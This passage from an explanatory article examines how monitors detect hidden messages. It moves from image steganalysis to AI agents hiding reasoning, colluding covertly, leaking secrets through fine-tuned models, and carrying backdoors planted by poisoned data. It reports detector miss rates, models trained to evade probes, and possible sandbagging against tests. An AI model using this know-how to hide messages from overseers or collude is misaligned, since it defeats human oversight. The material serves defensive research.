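If all the pairs in an innocent picture were as uneven as the one above, the picture would score about 10,000, so the test could hardly mistake it for one with a hidden message. But the test works badly on small payloads. If only 10% of the pixels carry bits, the counts become 1,180 and 820, and the pair scores 65 instead of 80. The monitor can't know that it started at 80. Better algorithms also use the relationship between a pixel's last bit and its other bits, and can sometimes detect this kind of embedding reliably when it uses only 1% of the available space. A monitor who has the original file, perhaps because the sender took the picture from a public website,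 can compare the two files.

### From hand-made tests to trained classifiers

The histogram test checks for the trace of one hiding method, and later methods avoid leaving it. Steganalysts therefore turned to machine learning. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers train a classifier on images known to be covers or stego objects, then use it to sort new images.

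In older systems, people chose the classifier's features. One feature might be how often neighbouring pixels differ by exactly one step, since hiding data tends to add small differences to smooth areas such as sky. Hiding data may shift each feature only slightly, but a classifier can combine thousands of them. Neural networks learn their own features from the pixels.

Training makes a detector more sensitive but also more dependent on its training images, because a classifier learns any difference between the two groups of images it was shown. The histogram test instead relies on a known effect of the embedding.

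### When the camera changes

A detector trained on pictures from one source often does worse on pictures from another, a problem steganalysts call *cover-source mismatch*. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) lists many possible causes, including differences in sensor, lens, image size and digital processing. A related problem arises when the sender's hiding method or the amount of hidden data differs from the training examples. *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (2023) points out that researchers typically train detectors on standard image databases, while an investigator seldom knows the exact source of a suspicious picture.

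Even a modest mismatch can make a threshold unreliable. Suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for innocent pictures and 3 for stego pictures. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 1% false alarms and catches 75% of stego pictures. If a noisier camera raises every score by 1, false alarms rise to 9%. If a smoother camera lowers every score by 1, false alarms nearly vanish, but the detector catches only 37% of stego pictures, and the monitor might wrongly find the lack of alarms reassuring.

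Updating an AI model is like changing the camera in image steganalysis. The new version may use different words, write longer answers or call its tools in a different order without hiding anything. Changing the system prompt or the sampling settings can have the same effect. A detector calibrated on output from before the change may therefore flag ordinary output, or miss messages it would have caught before.

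*Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* describes three ways to reduce the problem. The monitor can train one detector on a mixture of sources, train a detector for each source and use the one whose source is closest to the whole set of test images, or choose the closest detector for each image. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* suggests that the ultimate solution may be to recognise a mismatch and give no verdict.

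A company that runs its own model has an advantage over someone who inspects photographs, because it can produce thousands of outputs from each new version and recalibrate its detector before release. This works only if the new version isn't hiding messages in those outputs. A monitor who inspects other organisations' agents may not know when those organisations change models.

### What text detectors measure

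A simple detector for text compares the frequencies of words and short word sequences with those in innocent text. Another measure is *perplexity*, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 80 means that the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely ones. Many recent detectors instead take a pretrained language model such as BERT and train it further on examples of cover and stego text.

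Text that reads naturally may still be easy for these detectors to catch. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* describes a conflict between looking natural to readers and matching the statistics of innocent text. For example, a method that uses only the most likely words produces very smooth prose, but innocent text contains more unlikely words, so a detector can catch the method by its smoothness.

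The crudest methods of hiding messages are easy to detect. One uses Huffman coding, a standard way to compress data, which gives the shortest codes to the most likely tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of 99% and its code is the single bit 0. Encrypted message bits are 0 only half the time, so an unlikely token appears the other half. A monitor who can calculate the model's probabilities needs only three such positions, on average, to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the text hides something.

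More careful methods leave much less evidence. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki measured the relative entropy between GPT-2's normal token probabilities and those that several hiding methods produce. The last two columns of the table below apply the earlier bounds to their measurements, assuming an ideal monitor who knows the hiding method and the model's probabilities.

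| Hiding method | Relative entropy per token | Tokens needed for 100-to-1 evidence | Highest possible accuracy on one 128-bit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | 0.042 bits | about 160 | 84% |
| Arithmetic coding | 0.002 bits | about 3,400 | 56% |
| Adaptive dynamic grouping | 0.00016 bits | about 42,000 | 52% |
| Yan and Murawaki's range coding | 0 | no amount is enough | 50% |

The accuracies assume that half of the texts contain hidden messages. They are low partly because the messages are short. At four to six bits per token, 128 bits fit into about 20 to 30 tokens. A sender with an imperfect method may therefore still be fairly safe if the message is brief.

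### What a chance-level score shows

Yan and Murawaki also tested their method against trained detectors. With each of three language models, they generated 5,000 pairs of texts, each pairing an ordinary text with a stego text of the same length. They trained three detectors based on BERT and its relative RoBERTa. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Against SparSamp, an earlier provably secure method, they scored between 47.6% and 51.8%. Three people who judged a mixture of 250 ordinary and 250 stego texts from each model did no better, with accuracies from 46.6% to 50.6%.

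These scores show that the detectors found no usable difference between a model's ordinary text and its stego text, but they don't establish perfect security. With about 1,000 texts in a test set, chance typically moves the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish 50% from 52%. Adaptive dynamic grouping could produce the same scores on short messages, although its relative entropy isn't zero. The case for perfect security rests on the proof, and the experiment mainly checks for gross errors in the program.

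The scores are also weak evidence of how well detectors would work on real traffic. The same model wrote both the innocent text and the text with hidden messages, so the experiment, like the security proof, doesn't cover a channel where innocent messages come from people. Real senders may also reuse a key or run the program with the wrong settings, which would leave traces that a correct implementation doesn't. And the models that Karpov and Tailor and colleagues tested used much cruder codes, based on first letters and word lengths. A detector that scores 50% against range coding might catch most messages hidden with those codes.

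Detectors may also perform worse in practice than in the laboratory. One that scores 95% against crude codes in laboratory tests may fail on real traffic because of cover-source mismatch, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it has to classify.

### Looking for dependence between agents

When several agents work together, a monitor can look beyond single messages and test whether what one agent writes predicts what another does. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* proposes this for marketplaces where competing firms run the agents and no firm can see inside the others' models. The main measure is *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, which is zero if the two are independent.

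Suppose that in 20 rounds of a market, seller A opens with a word beginning with S in 10 rounds, and seller B holds its price in nine of those rounds but in only one of the other 10. A's opening letter then reveals about 0.53 bits per round about B's decision, and the monitor can measure this without knowing what the S-word means.

A pattern like this could be a coincidence, so the monitor runs a *permutation test*. It shuffles B's decisions among the 20 rounds many times and counts the matches after each shuffle. Shuffling breaks any link between the agents without changing how often A uses an S-word or how often B holds its price. On average, five of B's price holds fall in S-word rounds, and nine or more do so in only about one shuffle in 1,800. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* shuffles the agents' identities instead, because if the agents are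 innocent, it should make no difference which agent is paired with which outcome.

A monitor who tries 1,000 independent features, such as letters, lengths and delays, has about a 42% chance of finding at least one coincidence as strong as this. The monitor should therefore repeat the whole search after every shuffle and compare the best result from the real data with the best result from each shuffled version. The dependence may also have an innocent cause. If a shortage makes A write about "supply" and makes B hold its price, A's wording will correlate with B's pricing without any signal between them. Shuffling only among rounds with similar market conditions reduces this problem, but the monitor has to know which conditions matter.

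The proposed detector also checks word frequencies, message timing and patterns of tool calls, then combines everything into one score. Timing might reveal colluding agents even when their wording looks innocent.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

The monitor sets the threshold with *conformal calibration*, which uses only innocent episodes. With 999 of them and a target of 1% false alarms, it places the threshold at the tenth-highest score. A new innocent episode is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. This holds for any distribution of scores. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 episodes, with the threshold at the highest score.

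The guarantee fails if new episodes differ from the old ones. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, studied groups of agents that vote on a decision and groups that review computer code. They calibrated a detector for 1% false alarms on one task and tested it on the other. False alarms rose to 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other, although the detector still ranked colluding groups above innocent ones almost perfectly. Recalibrating the detector requires only innocent traffic from the new task.

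### Results for groups of agents

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for collusion detectors. In one test, an agent counts cards in blackjack and hides the count in ordinary table talk, and its partner uses the count to decide how much to bet. Claude models that read the conversations couldn't separate colluding games from innocent ones without examples of the kind of code involved. Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games when the researchers gave it examples of collusion from another task.

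Detectors that read the agents' internal activations did much better. The best detector on each model had an AUROC (the probability that a colluding game scores higher than an innocent one) of 0.99 to 1.00. But there were only 20 innocent games, and a detector with no false alarms in 20 games could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%. On six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging software or manipulating a share price, the best detector caught 38% of colluding runs at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate.

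All of these agents had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also used an outside test in which agents reviewed each other's work but couldn't exchange enough of it to check it properly, and some approved it anyway. The AUROC on this test ranged from 0.49, about chance, to 0.73. It isn't clear how many of the agents that approved the work were colluding and how many judged it badly.

A detector with a fairly good AUROC can still miss most collusion. If innocent and colluding scores follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is 0.76, but a threshold with 1% false alarms catches only 9% of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman found nearly the same result when they applied the NARCBench detector to 1,000 attempts at collusion in committees of three to eight agents. Its AUROC was 0.76, and it caught 7%.

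Monitors that read only the public discussion did somewhat better, but still missed most attempts:

| Monitor | Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Classifier based on word counts | 20% |
| Fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B as an AI judge | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B as an AI judge | 25% |

The AI judges did much better after the vote, because the votes revealed the result. Their AUROC was 0.97 when they judged after the vote and only had to find successful collusion, but 0.67 when they judged before it and had to find all attempts. In 57% of attempts, no colluding agent argued in public for the group's secret goal before the vote, so a reader often had little to find.

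*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' actions as well as their words. The agents cooperate on jobs such as dividing up software tasks, and the researchers can calculate each agent's *regret*, which is how much it would have gained by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. If a suspected pair has an average regret of 1 point and everyone else averages 3, the pair has an advantage of 2.

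The researchers tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel but no instruction to collude. The pair's advantage rose in 11 models, but an AI judge that read the messages raised its suspicion score by at least one point out of five in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward, each measure rose in 15 models. Reading messages may therefore miss collusion that shows up in actions. However, a rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce at least that many about one time in three. The private channel may also have helped the pair simply by giving them more room to communicate. In addition, the method requires the monitor to know which agents might be colluding.

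*Audit the Whisper*, another detector, uses only behaviour. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* notes that *Audit the Whisper* was tested on agents without tools and adapts only to codes within a fixed family. Those test results may not carry over to agents with tools.

### Why most alarms are false when hiding is rare

Even a detector that does well in tests can be hard to use if few messages hide anything. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a stego object, and a detector catches 90% of stego objects with 1% false alarms. In a million messages, it would give these results:

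| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stego objects | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Covers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All messages | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or about one in 112. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the monitor spends more than 800 hours finding 90 messages. The detector is still about 99% accurate overall, but a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

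Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few stego objects. Even if the detector caught all 100, only one flag in 101 would be right. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. Setting a threshold that strict by conformal calibration would take at least 11,000 innocent messages, and checking it properly would take many more.

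A second detector can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both detectors will flag 81 stego objects and about 100 covers, so 45% of the objects flagged by both will contain hidden messages. In practice, two detectors trained on similar data may both flag the same unusual writing style by mistake. A test that uses different evidence, such as the timing of messages or what the recipient does next, is more likely to make different mistakes.

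The monitor can also count flags by sender. An innocent agent that sends 1,000 messages should receive about 10 flags, while one that hides something in 5% of them should receive about 55. An innocent agent can also get a high count if it has a habit that repeatedly sets off the detector, so the monitor needs to know that agent's normal rate.

Unless forensic investigators recover the hidden message from a suspicious file, they have only a statistic suggesting that somebody may have altered the file, and they usually need other evidence before they can act.

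## What does a monitor gain by watching the recipient or looking inside the model?

Statistical detectors help little with language models' written reasoning, because nobody can collect innocent examples without already knowing which texts hide something. Researchers have often asked a second language model whether the reasoning looks suspicious or illegible instead. This check can miss a hidden message that reads normally, or flag odd wording that is only a harmless leftover from training.

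Anwar and colleagues propose that the monitor measure how much a text helps its suspected recipient and compare that with how much it helps a similar agent without the key. This would replace trying to determine what innocent text looks like.

### Usable information

An encrypted letter may contain as much information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. *Usable information* is only the information that a particular kind of reader can exploit. Anwar and colleagues adapt the idea from Xu and colleagues (2020).

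To measure it, the monitor picks a task with known right answers and a way of scoring it, such as accuracy. An agent does the task without the text and then with it. If U is the best average score the agent can reach, the usable information in the text is

I = U(with the text) − U(without the text)

A text in French contains no usable information for an agent that reads only English. The same text may also contain plenty of usable information for one task and none for another.

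### The steganographic gap

The monitor makes this measurement for the suspected recipient and for a *comparison agent*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have the key. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two results:

gap = I(recipient) − I(comparison agent)

The normalised gap is the gap divided by I(recipient). It measures the share of the text's usefulness that is available only to the recipient. It is 1 if the text helps the recipient but not the comparison agent, and 0 if it helps both equally.

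Suppose one agent sends another a note before each of a series of yes-or-no questions, and the monitor suspects that the notes contain hidden hints. The results might look like this:

| | Accuracy without the notes | Accuracy with the notes | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected recipient | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Comparison agent | 55% | 61% | 6 points |

The gap is 24 percentage points, and the normalised gap is 24/30, or 0.8. A monitor who compared only the accuracies achieved with the notes would find a difference of 29 points, including the 5-point difference that existed without them.

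The gap combines four measured accuracies, so estimating it reliably takes a fair number of questions. If the errors are independent, chance typically moves the estimate by about 9 percentage points with 100 questions and about 3 with 1,000.

Anwar and colleagues test whether a single model is hiding its reasoning from a monitor by giving the written reasoning to both the model and the comparison agent and telling them to answer immediately. This keeps either from making up for an unreadable text by working out the answer from scratch.

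### Exposing a perfectly secure message

In the earlier one-time pad example, a sender hides one bit in the choice between "Hello" and "Hi", and the greetings look the same as innocent ones however many the monitor collects. Suppose each hidden bit encodes whether a share price will rise. The recipient predicts correctly every time, while a comparison agent that reads the same greetings is right half the time, so the normalised gap is 1.

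A correct prediction is twice as likely when the recipient has a hint as when it is guessing, so seven in a row favour a hint by 128 to 1. The monitor could not have got this evidence from the greetings, however many it read. It still has to rule out other explanations, such as the recipient having a private source of market news.

Statistical tests generally get stronger as the payload grows, but the gap depends on how useful the payload is, so one decisive bit can produce a large gap and a long hidden file unrelated to the task produces none. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies which company's model wrote a text. A statistical detector might find it, but the gap would be zero on any task the identifier doesn't help with.

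The older theory is a special case of this one. Suppose half of the texts carry a payload, the task is to say whether a given text does, and the recipient is always right. If the total variation distance between covers and stego objects is 0.1, the best possible comparison agent is right 55% of the time. That is 5 percentage points better than guessing, while the recipient does 50 points better, so the normalised gap is (50 − 5)/50 = 0.9. For this task, the normalised gap is always 1 minus the total variation distance, so it reaches its maximum of 1 under perfect security, where the distance is zero.

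### What the experiments found

Anwar and colleagues had to simulate hidden reasoning because models are not yet good at it. In the simplest test, the model Qwen2.5-14B read its own reasoning in plain English, while the comparison agent read a version with some words scrambled by a simple letter cipher. When the comparison agent was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no words scrambled to 1 with all words scrambled. The researchers created this gap themselves, so the result mainly confirms that the measure behaves as intended.

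A harder test used models that had learned codewords. The task was to track a coin through a series of flips, and the researchers penalised the models in training for writing "heads" or "tails". One model learned to write "Sun" and "Moon" instead. Another learned two words for each side, "Sun" and "East" for heads and "Moon" and "West" for tails. This second model's reasoning raised its own accuracy by 52 points but raised that of a model with no codewords by only about 4, a normalised gap of 0.92. The gap fell to 0.29 when the comparison was with the model that knew "Sun" and "Moon".

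The gap was 0.70 when the two-codeword model was the recipient and the comparison agent knew no codewords. The comparison agent was missing two codewords both in this case and in the one with a gap of 0.29, so a monitor can't estimate the gap by counting the codewords the comparison agent is missing. When the researchers made the comparison agent reason for longer about the two-codeword texts, it identified the codewords more often and the gap shrank.

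The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while it wrote programs with planted backdoors. The recipient and the comparison agents had to extract the secret input that activates the backdoor. The gap grew steadily as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000.

In another experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications and then decided each case from its own summary. The training data rejected every English applicant and accepted every Welsh one, and the researchers penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh applicants in a positive one. But an untrained copy predicted the decisions from the summaries just as well, with about 88% accuracy, and gained more from them than the trained model did. Any capable reader could follow the code, so the method correctly found no positive gap.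 Anwar and colleagues add that much longer training turned the public code into a private one in an earlier version of this experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

### What the gap depends on

The result depends on the task the monitor chooses. The letter cipher in the first experiment leaves digits unchanged, so scrambled solutions to maths problems were still nearly as useful for finding the answer, and the gap stayed near zero. On the same texts, the gap rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the model had mentioned being tested. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden payload is useless for all of them. Adding tasks can therefore reduce the number of payloads the monitor misses, but not to zero.

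A test can also miss a hidden message if the recipient lacks the information it needs to use it. Suppose a hidden instruction is to do the opposite of whatever tomorrow's bulletin recommends. A monitor who tests the recipient without the bulletin measures a gap of zero, even though the instruction would have an effect once the bulletin came out. Agents that browse the web see many things that a monitor can't reproduce in a test.

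A monitor can raise a false alarm if the recipient is better than the comparison agent at reading a difficult text, because the recipient then gains more from the text even when nobody has hidden anything. In an example from Anwar and colleagues, one agent reads a noisy measurement properly and is right 69% of the time, while the other always gives the same answer and is right 50% of the time. Subtracting each agent's starting accuracy doesn't help, because the agents differ in how well they use the text. The researchers recommend trying several comparison agents of varying ability. A gap that persists with the most capable ones is better evidence of hiding, though it still doesn't show that the sender intended it.

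An agent that refuses the task or returns an empty answer gets the same score as one that can't read the message. Refusals and empty answers therefore make the gap look too large when they come from the comparison agent and too small when they come from the recipient. This problem may have affected the cipher experiment, in which the gap was larger with comparison agents based on GPT-5 than with those based on the older GPT-4.1. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because models related to the sender partly understand its cipher, or because the newer models have stricter safeguards. Counting refusals and empty answers separately from wrong ones would be sensible.

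A recipient that knows about the test could also underperform on purpose. To hide the gap without attracting attention, it would have to match the comparison agent's performance fairly closely. This is difficult if the monitor keeps that agent's identity secret or uses several comparison agents.

### Does paraphrasing lower performance?

A simpler test, which needs no comparison agent, is to reword the model's reasoning. If the reasoning contains a code, rewording should destroy it, and whoever relies on the code should do worse. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only leading AI company that had publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning by April 2026, and its test works this way. Roger described the method in 2025.

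Anthropic worries that a model might invent a code during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. To check for this, testers collect reasoning that led to correct answers and have another model paraphrase it. They then take two copies of the model from before reinforcement learning, train one on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrases, and compare how well the copies solve new problems. If both copies do equally well, the testers have some evidence that the original reasoning did not depend on a code.

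The conclusion holds only if paraphrasing removes the code and leaves everything else intact. Anwar and colleagues tested this assumption with six simple codes that each signalled a loan applicant's nationality in a summary. A model trained on each code read it with 100% accuracy in the original summaries, whereas an agent that ignores the code can reach only about 70%. They tried a mild paraphraser, based on Roger's instructions, and a more aggressive one.

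| What carried the signal | Accuracy after mild paraphrasing | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrasing | Steganographic gap in the original summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% | 52 points |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% | 34 points |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% | 28 points |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 27 points |
| A neutral or a sceptical report | 100% | 95% | 48 points |
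| A favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 28 points |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one code out of six. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the last two, in which the meaning of the text carries the signal, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. A model trained on the original summaries and one trained on the paraphrased summaries could therefore perform equally well even though both sets contained the code.

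The aggressive paraphraser also introduced errors into 16% of the summaries. In one, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742. A model trained on such text might do worse because of the errors, and a tester could mistake the worse performance for evidence of a code.

The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, but this experiment was a favourable case for it. The comparison agent learned the task from 1,500 ordinary summaries by the untrained model, so the researchers did need innocent text. The gap was also inflated for the code in the headings, because the summaries were written in a style unfamiliar to the comparison agent. Once that agent rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which cuts the gap from 52 points to about 35. The researchers planted all the codes themselves, and acknowledge that codes that arise naturally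 in training may be easier to remove by paraphrasing. They tested only the paraphrasing, not the training that follows it.

In December 2026, Shiromani and three co-authors proposed another approach in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*. They aim to determine whether a model is capable of hidden reasoning by looking at transfer learning, the effect that training on one task has on performance in another. This would help a developer decide how far to trust the model's written reasoning, but it wouldn't identify which texts hide something, because a capable model may never use the ability.

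A developer can also try to make the reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning reveals more about its output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. Monitoring improved for all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor.

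### Looking for the secret inside the sender

Sometimes the monitor can't observe the recipient. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) considers a company that handles confidential data and runs a language model on its own machines to prevent leaks. Somebody has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in the ordinary text it writes. The company publishes that text, and an outsider with the key reads the secrets from it. The company will never see what the outsider does with the secrets, but it can examine the model.

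Statistics on the model's output are of limited use here. Fine-tuning is supposed to change what a model writes, so a difference from the original model is not evidence of a hidden message. When Westphal and colleagues hid one bit in each token, relative entropy and perplexity rose, but stayed within the range they consider typical of heavy fine-tuning. They also calculate that a model could hide 10 bits per token with a relative entropy of only 0.038 bits. That figure looks far too low, because it assumes that the required token is always the model's second choice, with a probability of 30%. With 10 bits, there are 1,024 possible payloads at every step, and most would require a much rarer token.

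Westphal and colleagues therefore use *activation probes*, which are small statistical models trained to predict something from a larger model's activations. The collusion detectors in the previous section also use activations, but they classify agents' behaviour as colluding or innocent, while these probes are meant to recover the secret itself.

The company can train such a probe without the attacker's key because it chooses the secrets itself. Westphal and colleagues put 1,000 different four-letter secrets into prompts, let the model respond, and recorded its activations at four layers. They trained probes to predict the secrets from the activations and tested their accuracy. They then repeated the process with the model from before the fine-tuning.

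The comparison with the original model is essential because both models read the secret in the prompt and have some trace of it in their activations. A model that is about to write the secret into its output has to keep it in a usable form until it generates the text, so a probe should find the secret more easily in that model than in the original, especially in the last layers.

Probes recovered the secret with up to 33% higher accuracy in the fine-tuned models than in the originals. In most cases the fine-tuned and original models looked similar up to the middle layers and then diverged. At the last layer, probes built using knowledge of how the code turned secrets into bits got 95 to 100% of the bits right in the fine-tuned models and about 60% in the originals. These probes failed on one of the codes. Probes that estimated the secret directly, which didn't require knowledge of the code,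 detected all of the main schemes.

In a further test, the researchers scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The direct probes still worked on three of the four fine-tuned models. The exception was a Ministral model in which the researchers had retrained all the weights. They measured success by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the predicted and true secrets, as lists of numbers, point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.35 to between 0.42 and 0.52. The probes that predicted bits succeeded in only three of eight cases.

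### When narrower wording restores detection

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) extended the work to five models and to secrets of any four keyboard characters, about 81 million possibilities. They used a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of activations, and a small neural network, which can also detect combinations of activations. To keep false alarms low, they flagged a model only if the probe did better on it than on the original model at every layer they checked.

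The linear probe missed one of the five models and the neural network missed a different one, so together they caught all five. The researchers set the threshold for 5% false alarms by rerunning the probes on the original models. That rate doesn't measure how often the probes would flag a harmlessly fine-tuned model, which is the kind a company would most want to distinguish from a leaking one.

Further training against detection then enabled all five models to evade both probes while still transmitting 58 to 79% of the secrets perfectly.

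Westphal and colleagues restored detection by changing only the test prompts. They replaced a growing share of the 2,000 varied prompts with prompts built from a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", in which only the bracketed words changed. The probes recovered more of the secret as that share grew, and both kinds could again tell all five models from the originals.

A simplified example shows why this helps. Suppose that prompts come in two wordings, A and B, and that one activation can be high or low. When the secret bit is 1, the activation is high with wording A and low with wording B. When the bit is 0, the pattern is reversed. In a test that uses both wordings equally, the activation is high half the time whatever the bit is, so a probe that reads only this activation can do no better than chance at guessing the bit. If every prompt uses wording A, a high activation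 always means the bit is 1.

A probe that also accounted for the wording could solve the two-wording case. But real prompts vary in thousands of ways, and the probe would need enough examples of each variation to learn what the activation means there. Fixing the wording removes the need for examples of every variation.

Westphal and colleagues generalize the argument by dividing the model's activations into a part that reflects only the wording of the prompt and a part that contains everything else, including the content. The secret must be somewhere in the activations, because the outsider can recover it from the output. If the content part looks the same as in an innocent model whatever the secret is, it can reveal the secret only in combination with the wording. The wording must then vary enough to conceal the whole secret. If the secret is four random keyboard characters, the wording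 needs about 26 bits of entropy, minus the information about the secret that the outsider fails to recover. If the wording has less entropy than that, the content part must differ from that of an innocent model.

The theorem guarantees that a difference exists, but not that a simple probe can find it, so the experiment is also needed. The theorem also relies on a clean division of the activations, which real models only approximate, and it applies only if the model keeps leaking secrets when given the restricted prompts. The five models did, but they had not been trained with this test in mind. A model that stopped leaking whenever it recognised the template would pass, so a company would be safer using several templates and keeping them secret.

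## Can a monitor spot a trigger in inputs or training data?

A trigger has to convey only one bit, "activate". The amount of evidence it leaves in an input depends on how often ordinary inputs happen to satisfy the trigger rule and on whether the monitor knows the rule.

Let p be the probability that an innocent input satisfies the rule. A monitor who knows the rule can catch every trigger by flagging every input that satisfies it, with a false-alarm rate of p. If p is 2^(−20), or about one in a million, each trigger provides 20 bits of evidence. This evidence may still leave doubt if triggers are very rare. In a billion inputs with one trigger, the monitor would flag the trigger and about 950 innocent inputs.

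A monitor who doesn't know the rule may learn nothing from a single trigger. For example, the rule might use a secret random key, with each key selecting a different, random-looking millionth of all innocent inputs. The attacker chooses a trigger at random from the inputs that satisfy the rule. To a monitor without the key, every innocent input is equally likely to satisfy it, so triggers have exactly the same distribution as innocent inputs. The relative entropy between the two distributions is therefore zero, and no test of one trigger can do better than guessing.

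### What repeated triggers give away

A backdoored model applies the same rule to every input, unlike a one-time pad, which uses fresh key bits for every message. Several triggers together can therefore reveal information that a single trigger does not.

Suppose the key has 128 bits, and a wrong key fits any particular trigger with probability p, which is about one in a million. Each trigger the monitor observes then rules out all but about a millionth of the remaining wrong keys.

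| Triggers observed | Wrong keys expected to fit all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2^108 |
| 3 | 2^68 |
| 6 | 2^8, or 256 |
| 7 | 2^(−12), or 1 in 4,096 |

Seven triggers are therefore enough to single out the key. In general, singling out a k-bit key takes about k/log₂(1/p) triggers. But finding the key may mean trying up to 2^128 keys, which would take a computer testing a trillion keys a second about ten billion billion years. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) draws the same distinction between having enough examples to determine a rule and being able to compute the rule from them.

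The calculation assumes that the key is random, that the monitor knows everything about the rule except the key, and that wrong keys fit inputs independently. It also assumes that the monitor knows which seven inputs were triggers, perhaps from investigating an incident. If the triggers are mixed in with a million ordinary inputs, a few of the 2^128 wrong keys will fit more than 30 inputs by chance, so the monitor needs about 35 triggers instead of seven. An attacker would also need a way to put such a rule into the model, and Kaneko proves that the labels of poisoned training data cannot do this.

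A fixed phrase is much easier to find, because every trigger contains it. The monitor can count word sequences in recent traffic and look for any that have suddenly become more common. The work grows with the amount of text, whereas searching for a key takes twice as long for each extra bit in the key. Forwarded emails and new product names also cause sudden repetition, so somebody would have to check the results. Kaneko notes that a defender can block a trigger that consists of one token, but an attacker with a richer rule can produce a new trigger for each one the defender blocks.

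Some trigger rules match many innocent inputs. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a backdoor that activates when a user's biography suggests they are a software engineer. If 2% of users are software engineers, a monitor who knows the rule will flag 2% of users, nearly all of whom don't know they are sending a trigger. These flags are false alarms about the sender's intent, but the backdoor still activates.

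### Poisoned training data as a batch of covers

A developer who trains a model on public text can treat the training documents as a batch of covers, a few of which an attacker may have planted to teach the model a trigger rule. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. They trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and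 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) persist through the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that such backdoors can persist.

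At these rates, pooling weak evidence is almost useless. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model would have trained on about 155 million of them. Suppose a feature appears in 20% of clean documents and 50% of poisoned ones, like "Thanks" in the earlier example. The 250 poisoned documents add 75 to the expected count, while random variation typically shifts the count by about 5,000. If half of all datasets are poisoned, a monitor who uses this count to judge whether a dataset is poisoned is right about 50.3% of the time. For the smallest model, with about 7 million documents, the monitor is right 51.4% of the time. Accuracy is lower for the largest model, as the square root law predicts, because it trains on more clean data but the same number of poisoned documents.

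Evidence that is strong in each document can still work. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that the best possible accuracy is at most

1/2 + (m/2) × TV

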